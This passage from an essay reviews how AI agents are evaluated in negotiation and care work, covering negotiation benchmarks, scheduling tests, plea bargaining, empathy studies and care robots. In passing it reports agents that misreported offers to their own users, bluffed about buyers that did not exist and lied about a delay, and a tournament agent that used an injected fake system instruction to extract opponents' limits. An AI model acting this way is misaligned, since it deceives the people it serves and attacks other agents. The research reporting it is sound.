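| Practised and planned | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

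The agent that both practised and planned easily beat the imitation agent, which gave way too readily. Against people, it did no better than the imitation agent had. The deals it reached with them were excellent, but 43% of the conversations ended without one. Lewis and colleagues had told the workers that they were dealing with other people, so prejudice against machines can't explain much of this failure rate. Failed talks scored zero, but this affected the results only when the opponent was someone who might refuse.

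A much larger test took its format from Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which experts submitted strategies for a game about cooperation. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent bargained with every other agent over a chair, a tenancy and a job contract. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in June 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

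Agents whose instructions emphasized warmth reached more deals but claimed less in them. Where there was room for joint gains, the extra deals more than made up for the softer terms. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and earns 50 points in each deal, while a harsh one closes 60% and earns 60. The warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the harsh one 36. One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it.

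Some newer tests use more realistic goods but keep the same kind of bargain. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests price bargaining with hidden reservation prices. A company can adapt the test by supplying its own catalogue, price history and product descriptions, but none of these inputs concerns what the buyer and seller have done for each other before.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, looked at what agents said as well as what they won. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the old task of dividing books, hats and balls. When one side's agent could consult a simulated user, that side earned 13.7% more on average, and misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers, although the game had none. Across the runs, misconduct had no correlation with payout, so nobody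 could have found it from the scores. The real transcripts show the same problem as the invented example of Ben's two sales.

Their list of misconduct also includes offering terms outside the game. In one case, an agent proposed a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed follow-on work. The researchers had reason to object, since the game did not include follow-on work, but it would be quite ordinary for a real engineer to accept less money now for the sake of future dealings.

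### Calendars with opposite values

*SocialReasoning-Bench* (Microsoft Research, 2026) treats scheduling a meeting as a negotiation, though colleagues who arrange one don't usually think of themselves as haggling. An assistant manages a user's calendar, and another agent requests a meeting. The assistant receives a value between 0 and 1 for each slot. The requester has the inverse values, so the best slot for one is the worst for the other. At least three slots are free on both calendars. The assistant scores 1 for booking the user's favourite of these, 0 for the least favourite, and between 0 and 1 for any other, depending on its value to the user.

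"Inverse" most naturally means one minus the user's value. Suppose the user values 10:00, 13:00 and 16:00 at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The requester then values them at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so each slot is worth a total of 1 to the two of them. Both gain by meeting, but no slot gives them a larger joint gain than another. Even if the designers used another formula, the two would still rank the slots in opposite order, so moving the meeting would always make one of them worse off, just as changing the price of the bicycle does for the buyer or the seller.

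The test did expose a real weakness, since people need representatives who can say no. The models nearly always booked a meeting, but the meeting times scored, on average, below the midpoint of the user's scale. In a companion task about buying a product, they gave away almost the whole surplus. Telling GPT-5.4 to advocate for the user raised its score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the purchase. These agents would have earned nearly full marks on an earlier kind of test that checked only whether the meeting got booked.

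Microsoft Research also scores the assistant's conduct by comparing each step with what a fixed "reasonable-agent" policy would do. That policy gathers information, opens with a favourable proposal and concedes only when it has run out of better options. A user might prefer an assistant that said, "She's just back from sick leave, so let her choose," but it would probably lose marks for both its conduct and the result. Microsoft Research acknowledges that "in practice, relationships matter," and gives the example of pushing a senior executive too hard over a meeting time.

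The values could include goodwill, so that slots the boss likes are worth more to a user who is keen to please her. This would account for feelings he already has, although the two sets of values would no longer be inverses. It would work less well for reasons he has not yet heard. For example, he may care a great deal about keeping 16:00 free until she mentions that she has to collect her son before then and could only dial in afterwards.

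*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses the same kind of calendar score as a training reward. The reward is (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min), where v is the principal's value for the chosen slot, and v_min and v_max are the values of the worst and best feasible slots. An agent that gets a higher reward by holding out for 10:00 will learn to hold out, and this reward gives it no incentive to consider who it is negotiating with.

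Other designers have turned scheduling into different activities. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the assistants work for two team leads of equal rank. Each lead's preferred slot is inconvenient for the other, but there is always exactly one compromise slot that both can accept. *CalBench* (2026) treats scheduling as a shared puzzle in which agents have to agree on a timetable that causes as little disruption as possible and keep their commitments consistent. In all of these tests, the designers decided before the first message whether the participants were rivals or partners, whereas people arranging a meeting often find that out as they go.

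### What a case is worth

Plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence, seems to have natural reservation prices. If a defendant has a 60% chance of being convicted and jailed for 30 days, his expected sentence at trial is 18 days. Leaving aside his attitude to risk and the ordeal of a trial, he should accept any offer below that. Legal scholars call this bargaining "in the shadow of the trial". *The Shadow Bargainers*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, reports a survey of more than 500 US public defenders in which some embraced this theory of their work and others rejected it.

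Recordings show why they might disagree. Maynard, in *The Structure of Discourse in Misdemeanor Plea Bargaining* (1984), analysed nearly ten hours of talk about 52 minor cases in a California court. In one, a defence lawyer proposed reducing a speeding charge to a lesser violation with a $25 fine. The prosecutor, who had already wondered whether the charge was "bankrupt", suggested $50. The defender laughed and said that "real misdemeanors go for fifty dollars". The prosecutor came down to $35, including a court fee, and they agreed. They reached the figure by arguing about what kind of offence this was.

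In another case, the police had found Cliff Johnson, aged 61, rummaging through a car. The prosecutor opened with three months in jail and the defender countered with 45 days. "He's just an old codger that", the defender began, and the prosecutor finished the sentence: "Steals a lot." One lawyer thought Johnson had not stolen anything, while the other considered it "a good auto burg". The prosecutor came down to 60 days as his last offer, the defender stayed at 45, and they put the case off until Friday. A scoring rule would record no deal and a gap of 15 days, but not that the lawyers still disagreed about what Johnson had done and what sort of man he was.

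Most of the cases involved less haggling than this. In 15 of the 52, one lawyer accepted the other's first proposal, and in 13 more, both took a position and one then gave way. Only three ended in a compromise. The lawyers postponed the other 21 or set them for trial. Maynard thinks the easy agreements came partly from the "going rates" for common offences, which everyone in the courthouse knew. When a defender asked for leniency for a woman who had taken a package of soap worth about a dollar, the prosecutor held out for the standard 24 hours in jail. After a postponement, she pleaded guilty to trespass instead of theft and served the same 24 hours.

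The lawyers started from going rates and argued about which one applied, so their talk did not create the value of a case from nothing. This is better for the formal model than the Johnson case alone would suggest, because a designer could write those rates down. But the designer would still have to decide in advance whether a case was ordinary or exceptional, which is what the lawyers were arguing about. Maynard studied a single court and did not draw a random sample, so his counts may not hold elsewhere.

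Employers and unions have to work out even more of what a test fixes in advance. Francis (1986), in *Some structures of negotiation talk*, found that negotiators establish through talk what the "issues" are and who the "parties" are. To count as one party, several people have to speak as a team, which a lone agent in a two-player game doesn't have to do. One member may start an answer and another finish it, and a careless remark can reveal that the team is divided.

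Bargaining can also be useful for reasons unrelated to the terms of the deal. In *Productive Conflict*, Putnam (1994) studied two negotiations between teachers and school boards and found that the sessions alerted each side to problems, cleared up misunderstandings, and built ties within and between the teams. A mediator who guessed the final salary figure at the start could have spared both sides weeks of meetings, but the teachers might then have had no chance to explain the problems in their classrooms.

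### Getting people to the table

The tests begin with two parties who are ready to bargain, but mediators often have to persuade people to take part first. Someone who telephones a community mediation service about a noisy neighbour typically wants an ally, and is disappointed that the mediator won't take sides. The conversation analysts Rein Sikveland and Elizabeth Stokoe studied recordings of such calls in *Dealing with Resistance in Initial Intake and Inquiry Calls to Mediation* (2016), and found that callers who had resisted mediation tended to agree when the mediator asked whether they would be "willing" to try it. A likely reason is that these callers had just described the neighbour as impossible to deal with, and saying yes let them show that they were reasonable themselves.

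The same pair examined police negotiators' conversations with suicidal people in *Should Police Negotiators Ask to "Talk" or "Speak" to Persons in Crisis?* (2020). Offers to "talk" met more resistance than offers to "speak". The verbs have nearly the same dictionary meaning, but people dismiss mere talk in a way they don't dismiss speaking.

Nobody assigned the words at random in either study, whereas Heritage and colleagues did so with the doctors' "something" and "anything". Negotiators may have chosen "speak" when the person was already softening. The effect of the doctors' question also wasn't found again in Britain, so a police force shouldn't expect too much from a change of verb. The recordings are better evidence of what negotiators do than of how much a verb matters. A negotiator and a man on a bridge have no surplus to divide, and for a long time the only issue may be whether he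 will answer at all.

### Measuring how the other side feels

The relational part of a bargain can be measured. In *What Do People Value When They Negotiate?* (2006), the psychologists Jared Curhan, Hillary Elfenbein and Heng Xu developed a questionnaire about what they call *subjective value*. Negotiators use it to report how they feel about the terms, themselves (whether they lost face, for example), the process and the relationship.

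These feelings can predict what happens later. *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (2009), by Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff, followed people who had negotiated job offers. Those who reported higher subjective value from the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of this, so an evaluator who had only the salaries would have missed the better predictor. The study doesn't prove that a pleasant negotiation causes later satisfaction, since a considerate employer may be pleasant at both stages, and cheerful people may give high ratings to everything.

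Curhan also worked on the tournament, in which agents filled in the questionnaire about each other. One agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, which tricked them into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for subjective value. The overall winner, which prepared at length before each negotiation, ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for its opponents' ratings.

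The raters, however, were language models, and each negotiation was a single encounter, so the questionnaire covered a relationship that would not continue after they filled it in. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the agents' ratings with those of people who negotiated against the same kinds of agent. They found a correlation of 0.54, which is respectable but means that each set of ratings accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other.

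### When the price is nearly everything

Someone who sells a fridge to a stranger from another town may care only about the money and whether the van turns up. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly argues that when firms let agents set contract terms, what matters is whether the agents advance the firm's economic interests, not whether they bargain like people. It therefore compares them with the best play that game theory prescribes. A large firm may have thousands of small suppliers, too many to negotiate with one by one, so an agent's average result is an obvious thing for it to measure.

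There is also evidence that people's social habits can leave everyone poorer. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In different rounds, an AI could advise them, comment on their plans or trade for them. Total gains rose significantly only when it could trade for them. People who had advice often overrode or softened the AI's proposals, returning to the less profitable trades that people make unaided. Players who were not using the AI also gained 21.6% more because of the better offers it made. Yet 44% of the participants liked the adviser best, and only 19% preferred to have the AI trade for them.

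The criticism of scored deals is weak when applied to a game like this, because the chips had fixed values, the players could say little to one another, and they owed each other nothing afterward. It is stronger when applied to the supplier example. Most firms hope to buy from the same suppliers again, and a supplier pressed into a bad deal this year may serve other customers first the next time parts are scarce.

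Even strangers respond to who they think is bargaining with them. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ran a game in which any two of three players could agree on how to split 12 points. All 2,234 participants were people, but the screen labelled some of them as AI to their opponents. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than the others (£0.73 compared with £0.88). They were left out of slightly more agreements, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements that included them. Describing the AI as a human's delegate made little difference. The players did not know their own labels, so they can't have caused the gap by acting like machines. An agent that does well against other agents may therefore get less for its user from people, even if it bargains just as well. The experiment used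 one American online sample and a stylized game, so the 18% figure may not hold in real markets.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them over real belongings in an office marketplace for a week. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee asked his agent to remember that he would be dealing with co-workers and wanted them to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Bargaining for an extra $5 on a lamp could therefore have been a bad result for him.

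In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model. The employees did not carry out the deals from these versions. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The employees did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got from the weaker one. A satisfaction survey alone would have missed the loss, so a test of agents that bargain for people needs an economic score as well as a measure of subjective value.

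### Who is bound when an agent agrees

The agents in the office market closed deals without asking anyone's approval. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologized for a late reply and falsely blamed it on a recent house move. Anthropic had promised the employees that they could carry out the exchanges their agents agreed on, and they did, so the trial did not show what happens when someone refuses.

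Some law for such transactions already exists, although Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about fares that its chatbot had given a customer, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is still unsettled how far these rules extend, for instance whether they cover an agent that exceeds its instructions or reveals its user's limit to an opponent like Inject+Voss.

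Having the user approve the final deal protects him only if the agent describes it accurately. Pan and colleagues included this step whenever a user was present, but agents misled their own users in 14.3% of the games. In one example, an agent reported an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. A user who approves a misreported offer may be bound by terms he didn't understand.

Microsoft Research says its two scores measure the agent's "duty of care" and compares the agent to a lawyer or an estate agent. A client can sue a lawyer or complain to the professional body, and the lawyers in Maynard's courthouse had to deal with the same colleagues in the next case. A model that scores low on care faces no such consequences, so the duty falls on the people who built it or sent it to bargain. If Ben's agent threatened to say the bicycle was stolen, Priya will want an explanation from Ben.

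## Care work

Accountability matters more in care work than in selling a bicycle, because if a carer misses a visit, somebody may go without a meal or spend the night in a chair. Much of the work is also physical, such as lifting, washing and feeding. Benchmarks of digital work leave out these physical tasks, but some still include care occupations because nurses and social workers also write documents.

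### The care plan as a deliverable

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a nursing care plan as an example of the work products that GDPval's tasks are based on. A plan for an 84-year-old woman going home after breaking her hip would list her problems (pain, poor appetite, a risk of falling), a goal for each, what staff should do, and when they should check on her.

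The people who wrote GDPval's tasks also wrote detailed scoring rubrics. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) sorts 8,915 of these criteria, from all kinds of occupation, into five types:

| What the criterion checks | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Whether the deliverable covers the required content | 86.6% |
| Numbers | 5.9% |
| Appearance and layout | 4.2% |
| Reasoning and argument | 2.2% |
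| Agreement between sources | 1.2% |

For the woman with the broken hip, a content criterion might check that the plan mentions a walking frame. It could also check that the plan records her wishes, but those would already have to be in the file. The score would be the same whether a nurse had spent half an hour finding them out or the task writer had made them up. Patwardhan and colleagues quote a nurse who praised the tasks for demanding "a keen ear for the physician's words", clinical accuracy and professional formatting. She didn't mention listening to patients, which the benchmark's scope excludes.

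Social workers' plans depend even more on other people. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) analyses the plans that a child welfare agency made with families. The objectives were fairly standard, but caseworkers fitted the activities to each family. For example, a child might attend school regularly, or a father might agree not to drink in front of his children. A model can easily write the second activity, but its usefulness depends on whether the father has actually agreed to it and whether someone he takes seriously will ask him about it next month.

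*MedSWFlow* (2026) describes a system that drafts such plans for medical social workers. In one case, a psychiatrist asked a social worker to assess the family of a 15-year-old at high risk of suicide and to reduce conflict over how fast the teenager should recover. The system's plan sensibly put immediate safety before the return to school. It left practitioners to verify the suicide risk, the guardian's consent and the family's readiness, which is much of what the psychiatrist had asked for.

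Good care plans still matter because a nurse coming on shift relies on the plan the last nurse wrote, and a model that drafts it well may give both nurses more time with patients. A high score on care plans is good evidence that a model can write them, but OpenAI acknowledges that most jobs involve more than tasks someone can write down.

### Asking for help at home

Recordings of home visits show what happens when someone carries out a plan. In *Language as Social Action* (2005), the conversation analyst Anna Lindström studied how older people in Sweden ask home helpers for practical assistance. They made different claims about what they were entitled to depending on whether they used a command, a question or a plain statement. Trine Heinemann compared two types of question in Danish home help in *"Will You or Can't You?"* (2006). People who asked "can't you" treated the request as one they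 had a right to make, while those who asked "will you" treated it as one they might not be entitled to make.

An invented visit shows how much can depend on this. Sara, a home helper, is putting compression stockings on Mrs Holm, who is 86. Mrs Holm says, "Can't you pull it up a bit more?" (turn 1). Sara pulls and asks, "There?" (turn 2). "That's it," says Mrs Holm (turn 3). Later, as Sara puts on her coat, Mrs Holm says, "The bulb's gone in the hall. I daren't get up on the chair any more" (turn 4). Sara asks, "Have you got a new one?" (turn 5). "In the drawer. But you've got your others to get to," says Mrs Holm (turn 6). Sara says, "You hold the torch, then" (turn 7), and changes the bulb.

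Stockings are on Sara's list of duties, and the request in turn 1 is worded accordingly. It is a negative question, like Ines's "you couldn't do my Thursday, could you?", but "can't you" leaves Sara little room to refuse, whereas Ines's wording made it easy for Colin to say no. In turn 2, Sara lets Mrs Holm decide when the job is finished, which is reasonable because only Mrs Holm can feel whether the stocking is pinching.

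Changing the bulb is not on the list. In turn 4, Mrs Holm reports a problem and explains why she can't solve it herself, but she doesn't ask for help. Her "any more" implies that she used to manage it. If Sara had said "oh dear" and left, she would not have refused anything. Instead, Sara asks about a new bulb, which shows that she has understood this as a request. Mrs Holm then mentions the other clients, which gives Sara a way to decline and shows that Mrs Holm knows she is asking for a favour. Sara hands her the torch so that they do the job together.

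A record of Sara's visit to Mrs Holm would list "stockings on", and perhaps "bulb replaced". It wouldn't show that Mrs Holm got help without having to beg for it, which may decide whether she mentions the next problem or climbs on the chair to fix it herself. Sara's employer might also object to her changing the bulb, because it made her late for her next client and she could have fallen.

Mrs Holm could tell a voice assistant to turn on a lamp without wondering whether she was entitled to ask. Albert, Hamann and Stokoe (2023), in *Conversational user interfaces in smart homecare interactions*, followed a disabled person, a care worker and a voice assistant over time. They concluded that such devices can add to what people can do at home but can't replace the delicate work of human care assistants. A follow-up, *Distributed agency in smart homecare interactions* (2024), argues that designers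 should start from detailed observation of real homecare. A test of the device alone would probably score whether it recognized a command and switched on the right lamp. It would miss the care worker pausing so that the device could hear, and what the disabled person could now do without the care worker's help.

Companionship raises a similar problem. Hall, Albert and Peel (2024) point out in *Doing Virtual Companionship with Alexa* that studies tend to treat companionship as a kind of friendship or a boost to wellbeing, and measure it with psychological scales or by asking people how they feel. These measures don't necessarily show how a person and a smart speaker keep each other company, if they do, but scales are better for finding out whether a lonely person has become less lonely.

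### Who said it was empathetic

Researchers comparing AI with human carers have mostly measured empathy by asking people to rate written replies. The best-known study is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), by John Ayers and colleagues. They took 195 questions posted on a public Reddit forum, each with a physician's reply, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Three health professionals rated each pair without knowing who had written which reply. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations, and rated 45.1% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The chatbot's replies were also longer, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52.

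Suppose a patient receives the message, "I'm so sorry you're facing this. I'll ring you on Friday, after the scan." Any reader can rate its *empathic wording*, but only the patient can report *feeling understood*. The sender has also taken on an *obligation* by promising to ring, and the patient can complain if no call comes on Friday. Ayers and colleagues measured the wording. The people who had posted the questions did not rate the answers, and the forum's physicians had not promised them anything further.

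Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 of the questions and varied both who wrote the reply and who readers were told had written it. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5.

| Real author | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
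| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The chatbot's text was rated higher than the physician's by 0.97 under one label and 1.07 under the other, about 1.02 on average. Changing the label from "chatbot" to "physician" raised the rating by 0.35 for one text and 0.25 for the other, about 0.30 on average. So the text mattered more than three times as much as the label. The label result is also less certain, because Ruben and colleagues excluded people who misremembered the reply's stated author, and the final sample has twice as many people told "physician" as told "chatbot". If the exclusions caused that imbalance, they may have affected the ratings too.

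Ruben and colleagues also left out replies that asked the patient for more information, because these implied that the conversation had continued. Only 12 of the original 195 cases had such replies, so leaving them out can't have changed the averages much. But it meant the study didn't assess questions like "How long have you had the numbness?", in which a doctor does what Colin did when he asked "Tuesday?"

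The human baseline was also weak because the physicians were volunteers answering strangers, often in a hurry. Ruben and colleagues warn that they probably don't represent doctors who are responsible for their own patients. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) still uses this kind of comparison. It compares GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with replies from physicians on Reddit, and the physicians again do much worse in most respects. A November 2026 article, *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, cites a review that pooled 13 comparisons and found that AI scored higher on perceived empathy. Most of the comparisons used text, many used raters who were not the patients, and they relied heavily on unvalidated questionnaires.

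### Believing that someone wrote it

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) had 6,282 participants rate replies to their own troubles in nine studies, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply that they believed either an AI or another participant was writing. An AI wrote every reply. People who thought a human had written theirs rated it as more empathetic than people who thought an AI had, by about a third of a standard deviation. Across the nine studies, the difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

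*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated that study with a different model and 272 participants. Participants rated what they read highly under both labels, with an average of 9.15 out of 10 for the human label and 8.46 for the AI label. The label had little effect on whether they thought the writer understood them, but a larger effect on whether they thought the writer shared their feelings or wanted to help.

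These experiments show that feeling understood depends on more than wording, because the label changed how people felt about text from the same source. Participants who received a reply labelled "human" valued it as another person's attention, although no person had written it. The experiments don't measure obligation, because nobody was going to ask these participants how they were the following week.

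People's reactions also depend on who they think the human sender is. Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, showed participants messages about a birth or a terminal illness and attributed them to a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. Participants valued a message more if it was attributed to someone emotionally close. The florist is human but has no particular reason to care about the baby, so the label "human" probably stands in for something more specific.

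In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, and were told truthfully which was which. In four studies, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the AI led by 0.83 points on a seven-point empathy scale. When trained crisis responders and other writers selected for their skill wrote them, the lead shrank to 0.18. In the last study, people described events from their own lives, and the AI led by 0.26. Each person in that study rated an AI reply to a situation for which they had wanted an AI, and a human reply to one for which they had wanted a human,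 so differences between the situations may have affected the ratings. The human writers were paid strangers, and Wenger and colleagues note that a friend might have done better.

Knowing who wrote a message can have a larger effect than it did in Ruben's experiment. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which raters preferred AI-written therapy transcripts until they learned who had written each one, and then preferred the human transcripts. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all the users described a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, but some still found it comforting.

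### Empathy in a medical rubric

Developers now score empathy automatically as part of larger medical tests. *ResidencyRL* (2026) uses 299 simulated patients, each with its own scoring rubric, and the criteria can include empathy. If a patient refuses to give information the AI asks for, the AI still scores 4 or 5 out of 5 on that criterion for making a proper attempt. This is fair to the AI, which can't force anyone to answer. But some patients refuse because of how the doctor asked, and the rule gives a clumsy question the same credit as a tactful one.

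*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) adapts a doctors' examination to video consultations and scores communication and counselling alongside diagnosis. It includes only items that a grader could verify from the recording. This restriction makes the grading more reliable, and conversation analysts would approve of relying on what the participants could see and hear. But it also excludes anything that happens after the call, such as whether the patient takes the tablets.

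The top mark in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) comes closer to capturing obligation. An AI can earn it by noticing a need that the patient didn't mention and acting on it, for instance by setting up a reminder for preventive care. Mentioning the need isn't enough. A good receptionist would do the same, but she would also face complaints if the reminder never arrived.

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for a system that documents medical visits, and reported that patients' emotions were hard to express as criteria. The system also sometimes recorded a clinician's personal anecdote as part of the patient's history. A doctor might say "my mother had the same operation" to reassure a patient, and the software may record it as a fact about the patient's family.

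### Where the work goes

A machine that takes over one part of care can create work elsewhere. Duke University's health system introduced Sepsis Watch, a program that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that is hard to diagnose in time. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how staff used it. Brown reports in *The hidden work created by artificial intelligence programs* that rapid-response nurses had to work out how to pass the program's risk scores to doctors and fit its alerts into the emergency department's routines, tasks the developers had not thought of.

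Elish uses "repair work" to mean the work of making a technology effective in a particular place. When a program predicts sepsis in a patient who doesn't look ill yet, the nurse who calls a busy doctor has to be persuasive without seeming to give orders. Elish said that the program had dramatically improved care for patients with sepsis, so the effort was worthwhile. But a test on old patient records would measure only how well the program predicts sepsis. A hospital that bought the program because of that score, without giving nurses time to make the calls, might get accurate alerts that nobody acted on.

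Care robots have caused similar trouble. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three of them, and describes the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Hug, a lifting machine, was meant to spare carers' backs, but they found it slow to wheel between rooms and soon largely stopped using it. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions so that residents could follow. Paro, a robotic seal, was more popular, but staff had to keep watch because one resident wouldn't eat or go to bed without it and another kept trying to remove its fur. Wright found that the robots tended to give carers more work with machines and less time with residents.

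This was one home, and the robots were early models. The economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston surveyed many Japanese nursing homes for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025) and found more encouraging results. Homes that adopted robots employed more people, kept them longer and used fewer physical restraints, and their carers shifted effort towards work that needs a human touch. Better-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the survey doesn't prove that the robots caused these differences. The link with employment was strongest for monitoring devices, which do different work from Pepper, so both accounts could be right.

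Wendy Moyle and colleagues also tested Paro in a large randomized trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017). They assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to Paro, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. In video recordings, residents with the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the switched-off one. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who had usual care. However, the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire.

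The switched-off robot seal was a clever control because it shows how much of the benefit comes from holding something soft. The trial measured the residents' mood and behaviour, as a trial of a treatment should. It had no group that spent the same fifteen minutes with an unhurried carer, which would have been a better comparison for a care home deciding how to spend its money.

### When a machine is better, or all there is

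Some people prefer to manage personal care without another person present. Many disabled people use toilets that wash and dry them so that they don't need someone else to do it, and they would prefer this privacy even if the helper were kind and skilled. But when Cory-Ann Smarr and colleagues asked 21 older Americans about household robots for *Domestic Robots for Older Adults* (2014), the participants preferred a robot for chores and fetching things but a person for personal care. They lived independently, so they were imagining help they didn't yet need.

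Talking about painful subjects can also be easier with a machine. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and showed more sadness than those who believed a person did. The absence of a relationship, which looks like a defect in other settings, helps here because there is no listener to think badly of the speaker.

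The realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is often a waiting list. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, while the rest waited. After four weeks, the chatbot group had improved considerably more. Their depression symptoms fell by about half on average. The trial shows that the chatbot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as a therapist. Staff also read the conversations and contacted participants who seemed to be at risk, so responsibility for the participants stayed with people.

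Evaluations of AI companions usually measure loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and that feeling heard was an important reason. Longer use may have a different effect. Deng and colleagues cite a four-week randomized trial that linked heavy chatbot use with greater loneliness and dependence, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

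Users also disagree about whether a chatbot should sound caring at all. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026) tested a chatbot for managing stress. One participant found its imitation of empathy annoying, while another called a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated. An average empathy score would not show this disagreement.

### Is the relationship part of the care?

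If a relationship is only a means of delivering care, a machine that delivers the same comfort and safety provides the same care. Wenger and colleagues set out a version of this view in which care is judged by whether the recipient feels comforted and gets what she needs, whatever the source. An AI is available at any hour, doesn't tire of hearing the same worry, and can help people who have nobody else. The experiments support this view in one respect, because people who received AI replies reported feeling heard.

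Others think the relationship is part of what care is. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into phases, one of which is taking responsibility for a need after noticing it. On this account, someone who is fed and washed has received only part of care if nobody has taken responsibility for their needs. Another argument is that a person's attention is valuable because they give up other things they could do with that time, as a friend does when they sit with you for an hour.

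The argument from effort is weaker than it seems as an account of how people react to text. Participants in Wenger's studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have been judging effort by length and polish, or answering as if the AI were a person. Either way, people can't reliably tell from a message how much effort went into it. In two of the studies, though, perceived effort affected participants' ratings of human replies more than their ratings of AI replies, so they may care more about effort when they think a person is involved.

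To see which parts of home care are constitutive, suppose Sara is in a bad mood and hardly speaks to Mrs Holm, but does everything on her list. Mrs Holm's daughter would probably say that her mother had been looked after, though not very nicely. Now suppose that Sara doesn't come and no one replaces her, but a tablet talks warmly to Mrs Holm all morning. Mrs Holm might enjoy the conversation and even feel understood, but her daughter would still complain to the agency that nobody had looked after her mother.

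This suggests that warmth is usually a means to good home care, while somebody's responsibility for the person is part of what makes it care. By contrast, a visit from a friend who is plainly there out of duty may hardly count as a friendly visit. For a single task, such as dispensing tablets at eight o'clock, the relationship may matter only as a way of getting the task done, and a reliable machine might do that better than Sara.

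An agency can be responsible for someone's care without having a human carry out each task. It could install a robot that puts on Mrs Holm's stockings and a sensor that detects falls, and still be looking after her. But it would have to send someone when the robot jammed or the sensor went off, and answer to her daughter if nobody came.

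## From a score to a claim: the argument and its objections

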